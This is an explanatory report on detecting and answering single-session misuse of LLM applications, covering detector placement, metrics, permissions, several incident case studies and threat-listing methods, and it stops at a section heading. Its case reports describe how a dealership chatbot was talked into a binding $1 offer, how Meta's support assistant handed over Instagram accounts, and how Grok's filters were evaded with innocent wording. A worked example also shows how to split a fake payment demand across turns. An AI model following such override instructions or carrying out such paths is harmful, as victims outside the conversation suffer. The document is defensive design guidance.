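# Runtime detection and response for single-session misuse of LLM applications

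## What single-session misuse is and how an application detects and answers it

A large language model (LLM) is a program that produces text in answer to text. An LLM application is a product that a developer builds around an LLM, such as a customer-service chat, a coding assistant or a travel agent that can book the flights it recommends. Single-session misuse is harm that a user intends and can cause within one conversation, with only an ordinary user's access. Runtime detection means noticing the misuse during the conversation. The response is what the application does next, such as blocking a message, asking a question, slowing down, ending the conversation or alerting staff.

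*AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a company whose old virtual assistant used decision-tree menus, which prevented unsafe exchanges by fixing every input and output in advance. Its replacement runs on an LLM and accepts whatever the customer types. This makes it easier for customers to serve themselves, but the developer can no longer list beforehand what they will ask for or how the assistant will respond.

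### The parts of an LLM application

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, define an LLM application as an LLM-based software system that manages user interactions, business logic and security policies. The model is only one component. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), a set of voluntary guidelines from Singapore's media and communications regulator, covers most of the others:

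- The input filter screens the user's message before it reaches the model, and may remove or anonymise parts of it.
- The system prompt holds the developer's standing instructions on tone, topics and limits.
- The knowledge base supplies documents or records, which the application retrieves and adds to the model's input.
- The output filter screens the model's reply before the user receives it. In applications that can act, it may also check the action.

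A tool is a function that the application can run, such as reading a record or sending an email, and a tool call is the model's request to run it. Zhang and colleagues divide the process into eight stages, which pass work back and forth between the model and the code around it. The user submits a message. The code gathers the list of available tools and sends it with the message to the model, which returns a draft or a tool call. If the model returns a tool call, the code runs the tool, adds the result to the prompt and sends it back for a final reply, which the code then delivers. The middle stages can repeat several times. Because ordinary code runs the tools, the developer can add a safety check between the model's request and the action.

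The examples below use one invented application, an online shop's assistant. It can look up the logged-in customer's orders, issue refunds of up to $200, and write a gift message and email it to any address the customer gives. The gift message is the awkward feature because it comes from the shop and reaches someone who took no part in the conversation.

### Sessions, turns and misuse

A session is one continuous interaction between one user and the application. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) represents it as an ordered sequence S = (t₁, …, tₙ), in which each turn tᵢ = (uᵢ, rᵢ) pairs a user's message with the model's reply. If the application has tools, a turn also has to include the actions the model takes with them. One turn with the shop assistant might contain a message, an order lookup, an email and a reply.

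For Zhang and colleagues, misuse is any use that violates an application's intended purpose, its governing policies or the law. Their examples range from phishing emails to the abuse of tools with excessive privileges. Single-session misuse is narrower because the user must intend the harm, use only the access that the application offers any customer, without stealing passwords or breaking into the servers, and be able to complete the misuse before the session closes. A user who writes a threatening gift message, for example, has completed the misuse once the shop's server sends it, even if the recipient opens it the next morning.

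Single-session misuse excludes honest error. A customer who mistypes an address may send a private message to a stranger, and a model may refund the wrong order by mistake, but nobody intended either outcome. A detector can observe only words and actions, not intent, and an honest customer will sometimes say and do the same things as a malicious one. The application's response to a detection therefore has to be tolerable for people who have done nothing wrong.

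Attacks by third parties are a different problem. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, an assistant searches a user's email and retrieves a message containing a claim that the search failed and a request to delete a project folder. This is called indirect prompt injection. An outsider plants instructions in material that the model will later read, and the user is the victim. In direct prompt injection, the user types the overriding instructions. A misuser may do this too, though a polite request is often enough. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies attacks on AI systems by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and the OECD's summary of that taxonomy lists direct injection, indirect injection and misuse separately.

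The definition also excludes campaigns, in which a user spreads a harmful project over many sessions or accounts. *Magnet* (2026) addresses these campaigns, which defences miss if they retain no data between conversations.

### Four points at which a detector can act

A detector is any rule, classifier or model that judges whether misuse is happening. Suppose a customer of the shop mentions in the first turn that a former partner has blocked their number. In the second turn, the customer asks whether the shop can send a gift message without the sender's name. In the third, the customer gives an email address and writes, "Say I'm looking forward to seeing you on Friday."

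The earliest point at which an application can check for misuse is the user's message, before the model has done anything. Blocking the message then saves the cost of running the model. But the third message is friendly when read on its own, so checking it alone could miss the misuse.

The output filter can then inspect the draft reply before the customer receives it, and may catch harmful text that an innocent-looking request has produced. In this case the draft probably reads "Of course, I'll send that now", which is no more suspicious than the request.

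The tool call is the third point, and it is the most important for harms that consist of an action, because the check can run before the email is sent. The check also has specific fields to examine, such as the function name, recipient and text. Microsoft introduced its Agent Control Specification, a format for writing such checks, with the example of an email agent that must not write to anyone outside the company. A short rule reads the recipient's address in the proposed call and denies the call if the address is external. The shop could not use this rule, since nearly every gift recipient is external. General text moderators are no substitute for checks on tool calls. *AgentTrust* (2026) points out that their verdict on a command that wipes a disk depends on the surrounding wording and not on the fact that the deletion is irreversible. OpenAI's developer guide, *Guardrails and human review*,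 recommends putting validation next to the tool that creates the side effect, partly because OpenAI's toolkit allows several models to work in a chain but runs input checks only on the first model and output checks only on the one that writes the final answer.

That leaves the session so far. Only here do the blocked number, the missing name and the appointment on Friday come together. Mishra and colleagues give the idea a formal definition. Let g(tᵢ) be a risk score that a detector computes from one turn alone, and let G(tᵢ | S₁…ᵢ₋₁) be a score that also uses the earlier turns. Risk has accumulated over a session if three things hold:

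1. the session as a whole violates the policy;
2. the highest value of g stays below the turn threshold τ;
3. the highest value of G reaches the session threshold θ.

The definition depends on which detectors are available. Fewer sessions meet it when the single-turn detector improves, and a harmful session that no available score can identify does not meet it. The definition therefore describes what a session-level detector adds, but a developer cannot use it to measure how much misuse both single-turn and session-level detectors miss.

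Commercial products place their checks at slightly different points. Microsoft's Foundry platform can check the user's input, the tool call, the tool's result and the output. Checking the tool's result is mainly useful for catching planted text. The Agent Control Specification has eight interception points, and at each one the application can pass a snapshot of the conversation and earlier tool calls. The session so far is therefore extra input for the detector, which a developer can supply at any of the other points.

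### Checks that hold up the reply and checks that run later

A blocking check makes the application wait for a verdict. A parallel check runs alongside the model, which saves time, but it may finish too late. OpenAI's *Guardrails*, the documentation for the company's JavaScript toolkit, notes that in parallel mode, the default, the model may already have run tools by the time an input check triggers. This may be acceptable for a chat that only answers questions, but not for the gift message, because the shop cannot recall an email after sending it.

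*GuardrailAgent* (2026), a defence that uses LLMs as detectors, took an average of 6.8 seconds to check an input and 3.6 seconds to check an output. A customer who waits for both checks is delayed by more than ten seconds, on top of the time the assistant needs for its own work. According to the survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), output checks can generally be expected to add more overhead than input checks, because they depend on the model's output and have more data to process. *GuardrailAgent* was slower on inputs, so a developer has to measure the particular detector. Zhang and colleagues propose a tiered system in which lightweight fixed rules check everything and an LLM examines only the risky or ambiguous cases.

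Other checks run after the reply has gone out or the session has closed, so they can be slow and thorough. They cannot prevent the first harm, but they can lead staff to suspend an account or warn a recipient. Human approval falls between the two kinds of check. The application saves its state, holds the tool call, and resumes when a person has approved or rejected it.

### How to measure a detector

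Most detectors produce a score, and the developer chooses a threshold above which the score triggers a response. In a running conversation the alert can go off at the first turn whose score exceeds the threshold, as in *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (2026). Take an invented month at the shop, with 10,100 sessions:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
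|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse sessions | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless sessions | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Recall is the share of misuse cases that the detector flags, here 90 of 100, or 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags, 200 of 10,000, or 2%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are misuse, 90 of 290, or 31%. Despite the high recall and low false-positive rate, more than two out of three alarms concern an innocent customer, because misuse is rare. On a test set with 100 misuse sessions and 100 harmless ones, the same detector would flag 90 and 2, and its precision would be 98%. A precision figure therefore means little unless the proportion of misuse among the cases is known.

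Raising the threshold lowers the false-positive rate and usually lowers recall too. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures the detector without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen misuse session scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If three misuse sessions score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three harmless ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the misuse session has the higher score in eight of the nine pairs, and the AUROC is 0.89.

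A high AUROC can be worthless if the two groups of sessions differ in some irrelevant way. Mishra and colleagues found that in CoSafe, a dataset of 1,800 sessions, every session in the gradual-risk group had three user turns and every session in the comparison group had one, so counting turns alone gives a perfect AUROC of 1.0. In their own benchmark, every session has eight turns, and they match the harmful sessions by topic with harmless ones, called benign twins.

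### Why permissions come first

Runtime detection supplements deterministic safeguards, meaning ordinary code that constrains what the system can do. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises designers to rely more on these safeguards than on attempts to keep malicious content away from the model, and to give the model no more privileges than the person it is dealing with, according to Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection*. The advice was written about prompt injection, but it also applies to single-session misuse. The shop's lookup tool should take the customer's identity from the login and never from the conversation, and the $200 ceiling should be in the payment code. If the ceiling were only in the system prompt, a persistent customer might persuade the model to exceed it.

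If an access rule can remove a harm with acceptable drawbacks, the developer should use it instead of a detector. The shop could offer five fixed greetings in place of free text. If it wants to allow personal messages, though, permissions can't separate a birthday wish from a threat, because both are the same permitted call by the same customer. More generally, Microsoft says that access control can establish whether a credential may use a resource, but not whether the call is still safe after everything that has happened in the conversation.

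Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, which prevents some of the remaining misuse but not all of it. The *International AI Safety Report* (November 2025) noted that prompt injection attacks were succeeding less often, but that sophisticated attackers given ten attempts still got past safeguards about half the time. Ten attempts fit easily into one session. An external detector can catch some of what a trained model lets through, and a developer can change the detector without retraining the model.

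### What each kind of evidence can show

In *An example safety case for safeguards against misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues call the existing evaluations of misuse safeguards a patchwork that is often hard to connect to real decisions. That seems fair, and it helps to know which conclusions each evaluation can support.

- Case reports establish that a kind of misuse has happened and how. They give no rate.
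- Design analysis works out what a user could do with the features on offer, whether or not anyone has tried it.
- Test design yields no findings about safety, but it decides whether two teams can get the same result from the same test.
- Controlled experiments compare detectors or responses on the same cases. Their weak point is the cases, which researchers often have to invent.
- Trials of the complete application show whether the parts work together. They include red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make the system fail, and its coverage stops at the attacks the testers think of.
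- Records from deployed systems come closest to real use, but misuse that nobody detected leaves no mark in the count of detections, and companies choose what to publish. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds limited evidence on how well safeguards work across real-world uses, and wide variation in how much developers disclose.

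## Case reports of misuse through an application's own features

### Tay and the one-dollar car

The best-known early case is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016, years before LLM applications were common. Anyone could write to it and read its answers. Some users had it repeat their words, others provoked it in conversation, and it was soon posting racist and antisemitic remarks. A single exchange could be enough to produce such a remark. Microsoft took Tay offline in less than a day, apologised, and blamed a coordinated attack by some users. A few of the posts insulted particular people, but most of the damage was to Microsoft's reputation.

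In December 2023, a visitor to the website of a Chevrolet dealership in Watsonville, California, tried out its sales chatbot, which ran on ChatGPT. The visitor sent two messages, first telling the chatbot to agree with everything the customer said and to call each answer a legally binding offer, then asking for a new Chevrolet Tahoe for one dollar. The chatbot accepted. No one received a car, and the dealership removed the chatbot after the visitor published screenshots.

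The dealership was lucky that its chatbot could only write text and was not connected to a sales system that could carry out its promise. The shop assistant is connected to a payment system, so a customer who talks it into an undeserved refund receives the money.

### Password resets through Meta's support assistant

In March 2026, Meta announced an AI support assistant, able to reset passwords, for all Facebook and Instagram accounts, according to 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*. By the end of May, people were using it to take over other people's Instagram accounts. Schneier on Security's *Hacking Meta’s AI Chatbot* (2026) reproduces a description of a video in which an attacker takes over an account in a single chat. The attacker asks the assistant to add a new email address to the target's account, and then chooses a new password at the end of the chat.

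The victims had no part in the chat. The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) list 20,225 people affected, from 17 April 2026. Meta told users in its *Notice of security incident* (2026) that the intruder might have seen their private messages, contact details and date of birth, and might have entered connected Facebook or Threads accounts. Meta did not know what, if anything, the attackers had read.

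Meta did not discover the problem until 31 May, six weeks later. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that attackers had defaced the Instagram accounts of the Obama White House and of the US Space Force's most senior enlisted member with pro-Iranian images that weekend, after instructions had begun to circulate on Telegram. Meta has not explained how it found out, but the timing suggests that the defacements alerted it, and an attacker who only read someone's messages would have been much harder to notice.

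Meta switched the tool off the same day, cancelled the outstanding reset links and made the affected users prove their identity again, which seems a quick response once the company knew. But The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* cites reports that more accounts were lost after a spokesperson had called the issue fixed, and claims on Telegram that the method still worked. Victims also told 404 Media that they had no way to reach a human.

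Press reports describe hackers tricking a chatbot, but in *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, Meta maintains that the tool "functioned as intended." It blames separate code for failing to check whether the email address supplied in the chat matched the one on the account. If Meta is right, the attacker did not need to trick the model, and a detector reading the conversation would have found a request for help with a lost account, which is what the tool is for.

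The usual rule of taking the customer's identity from the login doesn't help here either, because people who need account recovery can't log in. Ordinary code has to check some other proof of identity. Two-factor authentication, which asks for proof besides the password, kept attackers out of accounts whose owners had enabled it.

Meta's explanation is plausible, but it is also the most favorable one for its AI product. The company had chosen to give the assistant work that support staff used to do. A human agent relying on the same faulty check might have sent the same links, or might have become suspicious after repeated odd requests. There isn't enough information in the letter to determine which.

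Meta calls its count of 37 users in Nebraska an upper bound because some of the people who reset a password may have been the real account owners. The count also excludes users protected by two-factor authentication, so it does not measure attempts. Meta's letter does not give the total number of recovery chats, so readers cannot calculate what share were malicious.

### Editing photographs of real people with Grok

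Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which is part of the same corporate group as the social network X. The most detailed official account of its misuse is the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026). PIPEDA is Canada's privacy law for businesses.

From spring 2025, X users could tag the @Grok account in a conversation and ask it to edit an image, and it would post the result publicly in the same thread. In July, xAI installed a new image model that better preserved a person's facial likeness. On 23 and 24 December, X added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on the platform, including those posted by other people. The button led to Grok's separate website, but over the following days users also asked @Grok for sexualised versions of photographs of real people, some of them children.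 A single request could be enough to make and publish an image, usually of someone whose only involvement was appearing in a photograph online.

xAI did have safeguards. It told the Commissioner that it filtered inputs and outputs, for instance with classifiers that checked for key words such as "child", and that it compared images with databases of known abuse material. Users got round these measures with innocent-sounding words. A keyword filter has little to go on when the words are harmless and the harm depends on the photograph and on what the model will do with it. A database of known images is equally unhelpful against a picture that did not exist a minute earlier.

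Nobody knows how many images users made. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated about 3 million sexualised images between 29 December and 8 January, including more than 23,000 of children. A press estimate for nearly the same period was 1.8 million. The Commissioner cited both without endorsing either. AI Forensics, another nonprofit, examined a sample from the last week of December. Computer Weekly reports that 53% of those images contained people in "minimal attire", and that 81% of those people presented as women. The 53% figure is not a rate of misuse, because a user may ask for a beach picture of themselves.

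The dates are more informative than the totals. X and xAI say that they learned of the problem on 28 December and at once began searching for violating content. Their first technical restrictions came on 8 January. Nearly all of the Center's estimated 3 million images therefore date from after the companies knew. They tightened the rules in several steps:

| Date | Restriction |
|---|---|
| 8 January 2026 | xAI blocks requests to @Grok for sexualised images of identifiable people, and limits image generation through @Grok to paying subscribers |
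| 14 January | xAI extends the block to Grok's other versions; X announces geoblocking, which depends on the law where the user is |
| By June | xAI improves its detection of minors and of requests to remove or alter clothing, and ends free image generation in the "Imagine" tab of its own app |
| In testing in June | A detector that considers the context of a user's prompts |

It is hard to tell how well the restrictions worked. On 15 January, the Washington Times (2026) cited multiple reports that people could still make the edits X had just ruled out. In March, X told the Commissioner that violations had fallen by about half, but the Commissioner objected that it was unclear what total had halved. The AI Forensics data are a little more useful because they give a proportion of sampled images. The share showing people in minimal attire fell from over half to nearly 10% by 13 and 14 January.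 This suggests that the first restrictions had some effect, although bad publicity may also have changed what people asked for, and the share does not measure how many such images remained.

xAI had considered malicious use before the scandal. Its privacy assessment mentioned sexual exploitation and blackmail, and relied partly on limiting the number of requests from people who had not logged in. According to the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, though, xAI had not considered that a large number of users might do this at once, and it rated the occasional sexualised deepfake a "low" risk. A limit per user does little when thousands of users each make a few requests. Nor did xAI assess @Grok separately, since it regarded the account as another way of reaching an existing service. For the person in the photograph the difference was considerable, because images made in the standalone app stay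 private unless the user shares them.

### The legal reaction to Grok

X and xAI told the Commissioner that users bear primary responsibility for what they generate. In a Dutch court, xAI argued that it could not stop all abuse and should not be penalised for the acts of malicious users, according to Cyprus Mail's *Dutch court rules against Grok over AI generated undressing images* (2026). In July, xAI also sued a man who had used Grok to make sexualised images of adults and children, according to Moon's *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes* (2026).

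Authorities have mostly put the responsibility on the companies, with varying force:

- Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok in January, as Kurtenbach (2026), in *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal*, reported.
- An Amsterdam court banned the undressing of Dutch residents without their explicit consent on 26 March. It also barred X from offering Grok for as long as users could exploit it in this way. The penalty is €100,000 a day, up to €10 million, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory.
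- Canada's commissioner recommended in June that the companies suspend image generation until they could show that their safeguards worked. They declined, but promised quarterly reports with statistics. The commissioner has no power to compel them, as JURIST's *Canada privacy watchdog says Grok generates explicit deepfakes without users’ valid consent* (2026) explains.
- Britain's regulator opened a case in January. In October, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), it narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content, and it had still made no findings. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.
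- The European Commission's investigation was also unfinished in early December, when an EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, points out that X's three annual risk reports never mentioned Grok.
- In the United States, Minnesota banned nudification services from 1 August, and xAI failed to block the law, as TechSpot's *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps* (2026) reports. The attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon sued in November, according to Barmann (2026), in *Two States File Lawsuits Against X and SpaceX Over Sexualized Images*.

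People in the pictures have also gone to court. Jess Asato, a British member of parliament, asked the High Court in July to make xAI build permanent safeguards into Grok, according to *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok* (Stanciuc, 2026).

The American lawsuits allege that Grok had a "spicy mode" built to produce nudity (Scripps News, *Lawsuits allege Musk's Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity*, 2026). If so, some people were using the feature roughly as intended. Pornographic depictions of real people still broke xAI's usage policy, so they count as misuse. But a developer who advertises a feature for its edginess will find it harder to say which requests a detector should stop.

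### Whether one session was enough

In all four cases, one session was enough to cause the first instance of harm, but repetition had very different effects. A thousand more one-dollar Tahoes would have embarrassed the dealership further without injuring anyone. But each further takeover of an Instagram account harmed another person, and being one of 20,000 victims did not lessen that harm. The same is true of the people in the Grok images. Scale explains why governments reacted as they did, but one published image can make somebody lose a job or expose them to blackmail, both of which the Commissioner lists among the risks.

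The harm depended more on what the developer had connected to the model than on how clever the user was. Meta's assistant had authority over accounts that held private data. Whatever Tay and @Grok produced appeared immediately in front of an audience. The dealer's chatbot had no such authority, data or audience, and its case ended as a joke. Grok allows a rough comparison, since people could edit images through both the public account and the private app. The Commissioner found that the concerns arose mainly from @Grok on X. This is consistent with public exposure making the harm worse, although public images are also easier for journalists and researchers to find.

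The shop's gift message has reach of a narrower kind, to one inbox at a time.

### How these cases came to light

All four incidents became public because people could see the results. Tay and @Grok posted publicly, the dealership's visitor published screenshots, and the Instagram attackers vandalised famous accounts. Misuse with a private result is less likely to surface. When the Privacy Commissioner of Canada asked for a breakdown of harmful images, xAI replied that it had no reliable way to produce one for its standalone app. X gave a figure of 126 removed posts for Canada, but this covered only posts that users there had reported.

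News coverage also favours failures. If a detector had stopped the first hundred attempts on an Instagram account, there would have been no story. A threatening gift message from the shop would probably not make the news either, because the one frightened person who received it might not know that an AI application had written it, or whom to tell.

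## Design analysis: choosing a harm from what the application can do

Design analysis starts with a list of what the application can do and whom each capability could hurt. It can begin before release, whereas case reports reach a developer late and cover only harms that somebody noticed.

### Abuse cases and misuse cases

Software engineers have worked this way since the late 1990s. They often describe a planned system through use cases, each describing one complete interaction, such as withdrawing money from a cash machine. *Using Abuse Case Models for Security Requirements Analysis* (McDermott and Fox, 1999) adapted this method to security by defining an abuse case as a complete interaction that harms the system, one of its users, or anyone else with a stake in it.

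They define "complete" strictly. An interaction that reveals an encryption key to the wrong person is not yet an abuse case, because nobody has used the key to read or change anything. It becomes one if that person then posts the key on a public website. The rule is useful for LLM applications, where analysts may otherwise stop as soon as the model writes something it shouldn't. Under the rule, they must trace the interaction through to the harm and name the person harmed.

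McDermott and Fox also want each abuse case to include the smallest abuse of privilege that would do the damage. Someone who controls the whole server can do anything, so a designer learns very little from describing only that attacker. McDermott and Fox describe attackers by their resources, skills and objectives. In their example, an online laboratory for teaching computer security, a "Script Kiddie" works alone with other people's tools and spends about 24 hours on an attack, while a "Nazgul" has an organisation's budget and up to 90 days. A student who might copy a classmate's work appears as a separate "Malicious Student", to make clear that the same person is now playing another role. The profiles are also useful in testing, when testers with the same skills and resources try to carry out the abuse. For the shop assistant, a reasonable profile is a customer with an account, no technical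 training and one evening to spend.

Sindre and Opdahl, in *Capturing Security Requirements through Misuse Cases*, use an online shop to illustrate misuse cases, which are sequences of actions that the system should not allow and that cause a loss to the organisation or a particular person. They draw misuse cases in the same diagram as the system's normal functions and link the two wherever a misuse case uses a normal function. They consider this linking quite important because attackers can carry out many threats largely through those functions.

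Sindre and Opdahl's template has fields for the likely misuser, the people at risk and the worst outcome. It separates the requirement ("this must not happen") from the design ("this is how we prevent it"), so that a team can agree on the harm before discussing filters. They also point out that preventing the misuse that a function enables can be expensive, even if the function itself costs little to build. The cost of the function then includes that protection, and leaving the function out may be wiser.

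Evidence that the method works is modest. *Industrial experiences with Misuse Cases*, a thesis that followed one software team through workshops and interviews, found it easy to learn and use, but that doesn't show that it helps a team identify the attacks it will later face. McDermott and Fox themselves call their models deliberately ambiguous and incomplete, and unfit for high assurance.

LLM applications add a difficulty that neither pair had to face. A function such as "write a gift message" can produce any text, whereas "change password" in a conventional shop does one thing. A diagram with one box per function therefore puts most of the possible harms in a single box, without distinguishing them.

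### Listing what a hostile user could do

A practical way round this is to list what the application has, in four categories:

- the data it can read;
- the tools it can run;
- the audience that its output reaches;
- its authority, meaning both what it may decide and the trust that people place in its name.

Most of the damage at Meta and on X came from such connections. For each item, the analyst asks what a hostile user could do with it, and to whom. For the shop assistant, the answers include these:

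| What the assistant has | What a hostile customer might do | Who would suffer |
|---|---|---|
| Data: order records | Read another customer's home address | The other customer |
| Tool: refunds of up to $200 | Claim money for a parcel that arrived | The shop |
| Audience: any email address | Threaten or deceive somebody | The recipient |
| Authority: the shop's name | Get the assistant to say something offensive, and publish it | The shop |
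| Authority: the shop's email address | Make a false demand for payment look official | The recipient |

The analyst then traces the shortest path to each harm, meaning the fewest turns and tool calls needed from the start of the session. For the false demand for payment, the customer gives the assistant an email address and asks it to send a message saying that a present is waiting and that the recipient must first pay a small delivery charge through a link. If the model complies, the path takes one turn and one tool call, which sends the email. If it refuses, the customer can ask for a friendly note first and add "a line about the delivery charge" later. Both versions end in the same tool call, so the last useful check has to be at that call.

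Some paths are blocked. A customer can't get somebody else's address if the lookup tool returns only the logged-in customer's records. Other paths combine items that look harmless when listed separately. For example, a scammer could place a cheap order for the victim and have the assistant look it up, so that the message quotes a genuine order number.

### Tools that help people think of harms

A small team soon runs out of ideas for possible harms, and researchers have built several tools to help. *AHA!* (Buçinca, Pham and colleagues, 2023) used a grid for each of five imagined AI systems, such as one that screens job applicants. The rows were the people affected and the columns were errors, such as rejecting a good candidate. For each cell, crowd workers (98 in all) and the language model GPT-3 completed a short story with a possible harm. This produced 4,113 examples, of which the researchers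 judged 7% not meaningful. The crowd and GPT-3 together found more kinds of harm than either alone. For a system that monitors employees' messages, the combined average was 19.2 per affected group, against 13.7 for the crowd and 14.1 for GPT-3. Nine professionals who reviewed the results found harms they thought they would have missed, but noted that instead of thinking up harms, they might have to read through a very long list of them.

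The grid has no column for a hostile user. In pilot runs, the stories didn't specify what would happen to the system's verdict, and both the crowd and GPT-3 tended to describe problematic uses of the system. The researchers made the stories more specific to prevent these answers, but an analysis of misuse would keep them.

*Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023) reports a classroom study in which teams filled in one of three established assessment forms for an imagined video chatbot. It concludes that such forms can help people imagine harms and ways to reduce them.

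*Farsight* (2024) is the most carefully controlled of the early studies. Farsight is a tool that shows people news of related incidents while they write a prompt for an LLM, together with uses, affected people and harms that an LLM suggests. The experiment involved 42 people at Google who build AI prototypes. Each spent up to ten minutes listing the harms of an email summariser without help, then worked on a different product with one of three aids, and finally listed the harms of an article summariser, again without help. Random assignment gave 14 people to each aid:

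| Aid | Change in number of harms listed without help |
|---|---|
| Farsight | +2.42 |
| Farsight Lite, a reduced version | +3.00 |
| A written guide assembled from existing resources | −0.14 |

Both versions of the tool also led more people to consider deliberate misuse than the guide did. The harms people listed were rated no more likely or severe than before, but the study could hardly have detected such a change because the raters barely agreed. Seven people, four of whom also wrote the paper, scored the harms. Their agreement was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The statistical test also compared each group's change with zero rather than with the other groups' changes, so the tool's advantage over the guide in unaided work is less certain than it looks in the table.

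*When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia, 2026) compared teams with and without an AI assistant in ten workshops with 54 participants. Teams with the assistant listed 48% more effects of a companion chatbot, and their lists scored higher on six of eight quality measures, though not on uniqueness or novelty. For software that allocates donated kidneys, they listed 22% more effects, with little improvement in quality. The shop assistant is much closer to the chatbot than to the kidney software, since most people know what can go wrong in a shop.

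Participants preferred to think of their own ideas first and turn to the AI when they got stuck. One said that under time pressure the team became "less critical of what the tool said". It therefore seems sensible to write the list by hand before asking an LLM what is missing.

The most recent tool searches for precedents. Tang, Zhang and Huang (2026), in *RiskLens*, collected 2,034 AI incidents and 10,443 products, and trained a model to rank the incidents by their relevance to a given product. An LLM first describes the product P and the incident I by eight features, such as application domain, target users and type of output. The relevance score is

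ŷ(P, I) = σ(Σ βᵢmᵢ + β_text · sim + b),

where mᵢ is 1 if product and incident match on feature i and 0 if they don't, sim is the similarity of the two descriptions, the weights β and the constant b come from training, and σ squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1.

The ranking beat a generic alternative in 86.2% of comparisons. An LLM judged those comparisons, with a human check on a sample, and the model was trained on an LLM's relevance ratings, so the figure largely measures agreement between LLMs. None of the eight features describes the product's tools or authority, so a search for precedents to the shop assistant might miss the Instagram takeovers, which are instructive because Meta's assistant could act on accounts. Tang and colleagues added 13 more features, including existing safeguards and vulnerable groups, based on a study with 21 participants.

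None of these studies followed a product after release to find out whether users did what the list predicted.

### Narrowing the list

The list will contain more harms than the developer can test. IMDA's Starter Kit describes two ways to choose among them. In structured down-selection, the developer starts from a comprehensive risk framework and rates how much each entry matters for the application. In the bottom-up approach, the developer starts from what matters to the organisation and the people affected, and turns to regulations later. IMDA considers structured down-selection more reassuring when the stakes are high. The bottom-up approach is often faster, but the developer may have to justify the choice afterwards.

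For single-session misuse, the bottom-up approach seems the better place to start. The Starter Kit covers five general risks: inaccuracy, bias, undesirable content, data leakage and vulnerability to adversarial prompts. A designer would probably put the false demand for payment under undesirable content, alongside swearing, and could easily overlook the person who receives it.

IMDA's simple method for ranking risks begins with common usage scenarios, so it can miss misuse, which is usually uncommon. It can still identify misuse if someone considers who stands to gain. CREX, a startup whose platform produces carbon reports for hotels, followed these steps and listed manipulation among its risks, such as a prompt that makes the system report zero emissions. A hotel with a poor emissions record would have an obvious motive to use such a prompt.

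For a finer rating, IMDA lists factors that raise the severity or likelihood of a problem. Applied to the shop assistant, they give a mixed picture:

| Factor | The shop assistant |
|---|---|
| **Severity** | |
| High-stakes subject, such as health | No |
| Effect on people, including non-users and vulnerable groups | Gift recipients, some of them vulnerable |
| Internal or public | Public |
| Connected systems | Payments and email |
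| **Likelihood** | |
| Human oversight | None before an email goes out |
| Volume of output | Too high for staff to read everything |
| Safety tests of the underlying model | Depends on the model |
| Fine-tuning, which can erode the model's safeguards | None |
| Open-ended input | Yes |
| Complex tasks | Mostly simple |

The likelihood factors all cover how easily the application can go wrong, but they leave out how many people want it to go wrong and how much they would earn. An analyst of misuse has to add an estimate of motive, which will often be a guess.

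*Measuring What Matters* (Goh, Khoo and colleagues, 2025) presents advice from GovTech Singapore, the government's technology agency, on building an organisation's own list of risks. The first of its two principles is to adapt general risks to the organisation. A team compiles risks from published frameworks and relevant laws, considers how each would appear in its own products, and checks the result with legal, product, technical and compliance staff. A maker of aircraft parts, for example, may care a great deal about wrong technical answers and little about hateful content, while the developer of a companion chatbot would have the opposite priorities.

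The second principle is practicality. Goh and colleagues recommend focusing on concrete, present-day harms, taking definitions from law where possible, and separating two risks only if they call for different countermeasures. The same check and the same response would deal with a fake delivery charge and a fake customs fee, so the shop does not need separate entries for them. A threat needs its own entry because the shop might want to alert a person about it.

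GovTech's own list has three main categories: undesirable content, specialised advice and political content. They suit government chatbots that answer questions, the kind the agency tested in its pilot. All three concern what a chatbot writes, so a developer whose application sends emails or moves money would have to add categories for actions.

### Whether internal applications are safer

IMDA illustrates its method with a medical chatbot that summarises patients' histories and advises on how urgently they need care. IMDA rates inaccuracy and bias as concerns, but says data leakage and adversarial prompts "could be less of a concern" because the application is internal.

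That is true of outsiders, who can't reach the chatbot. But a nurse might want to read a former partner's medical history. If the chatbot can open only the records that this nurse may already open, and logs each request, the hospital's existing controls still apply and the chatbot adds little beyond speed, so IMDA's ranking is defensible. If the chatbot uses its own account with access to every patient's records, the nurse can ask for a summary without needing an adversarial prompt. The victim is a patient who took no part in the conversation.

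The word "internal" therefore indicates something about how many people could misuse the application, but very little about how much harm each could do. Listing a "Malicious Nurse" as a separate actor, as McDermott and Fox recommend, would have exposed the problem early. IMDA hedges its ranking and elsewhere advises running a few simple leakage tests even on internal applications. But a hospital could still copy the low rating into its own risk list without checking what the chatbot can read.

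### Reasonably foreseeable misuse in European law

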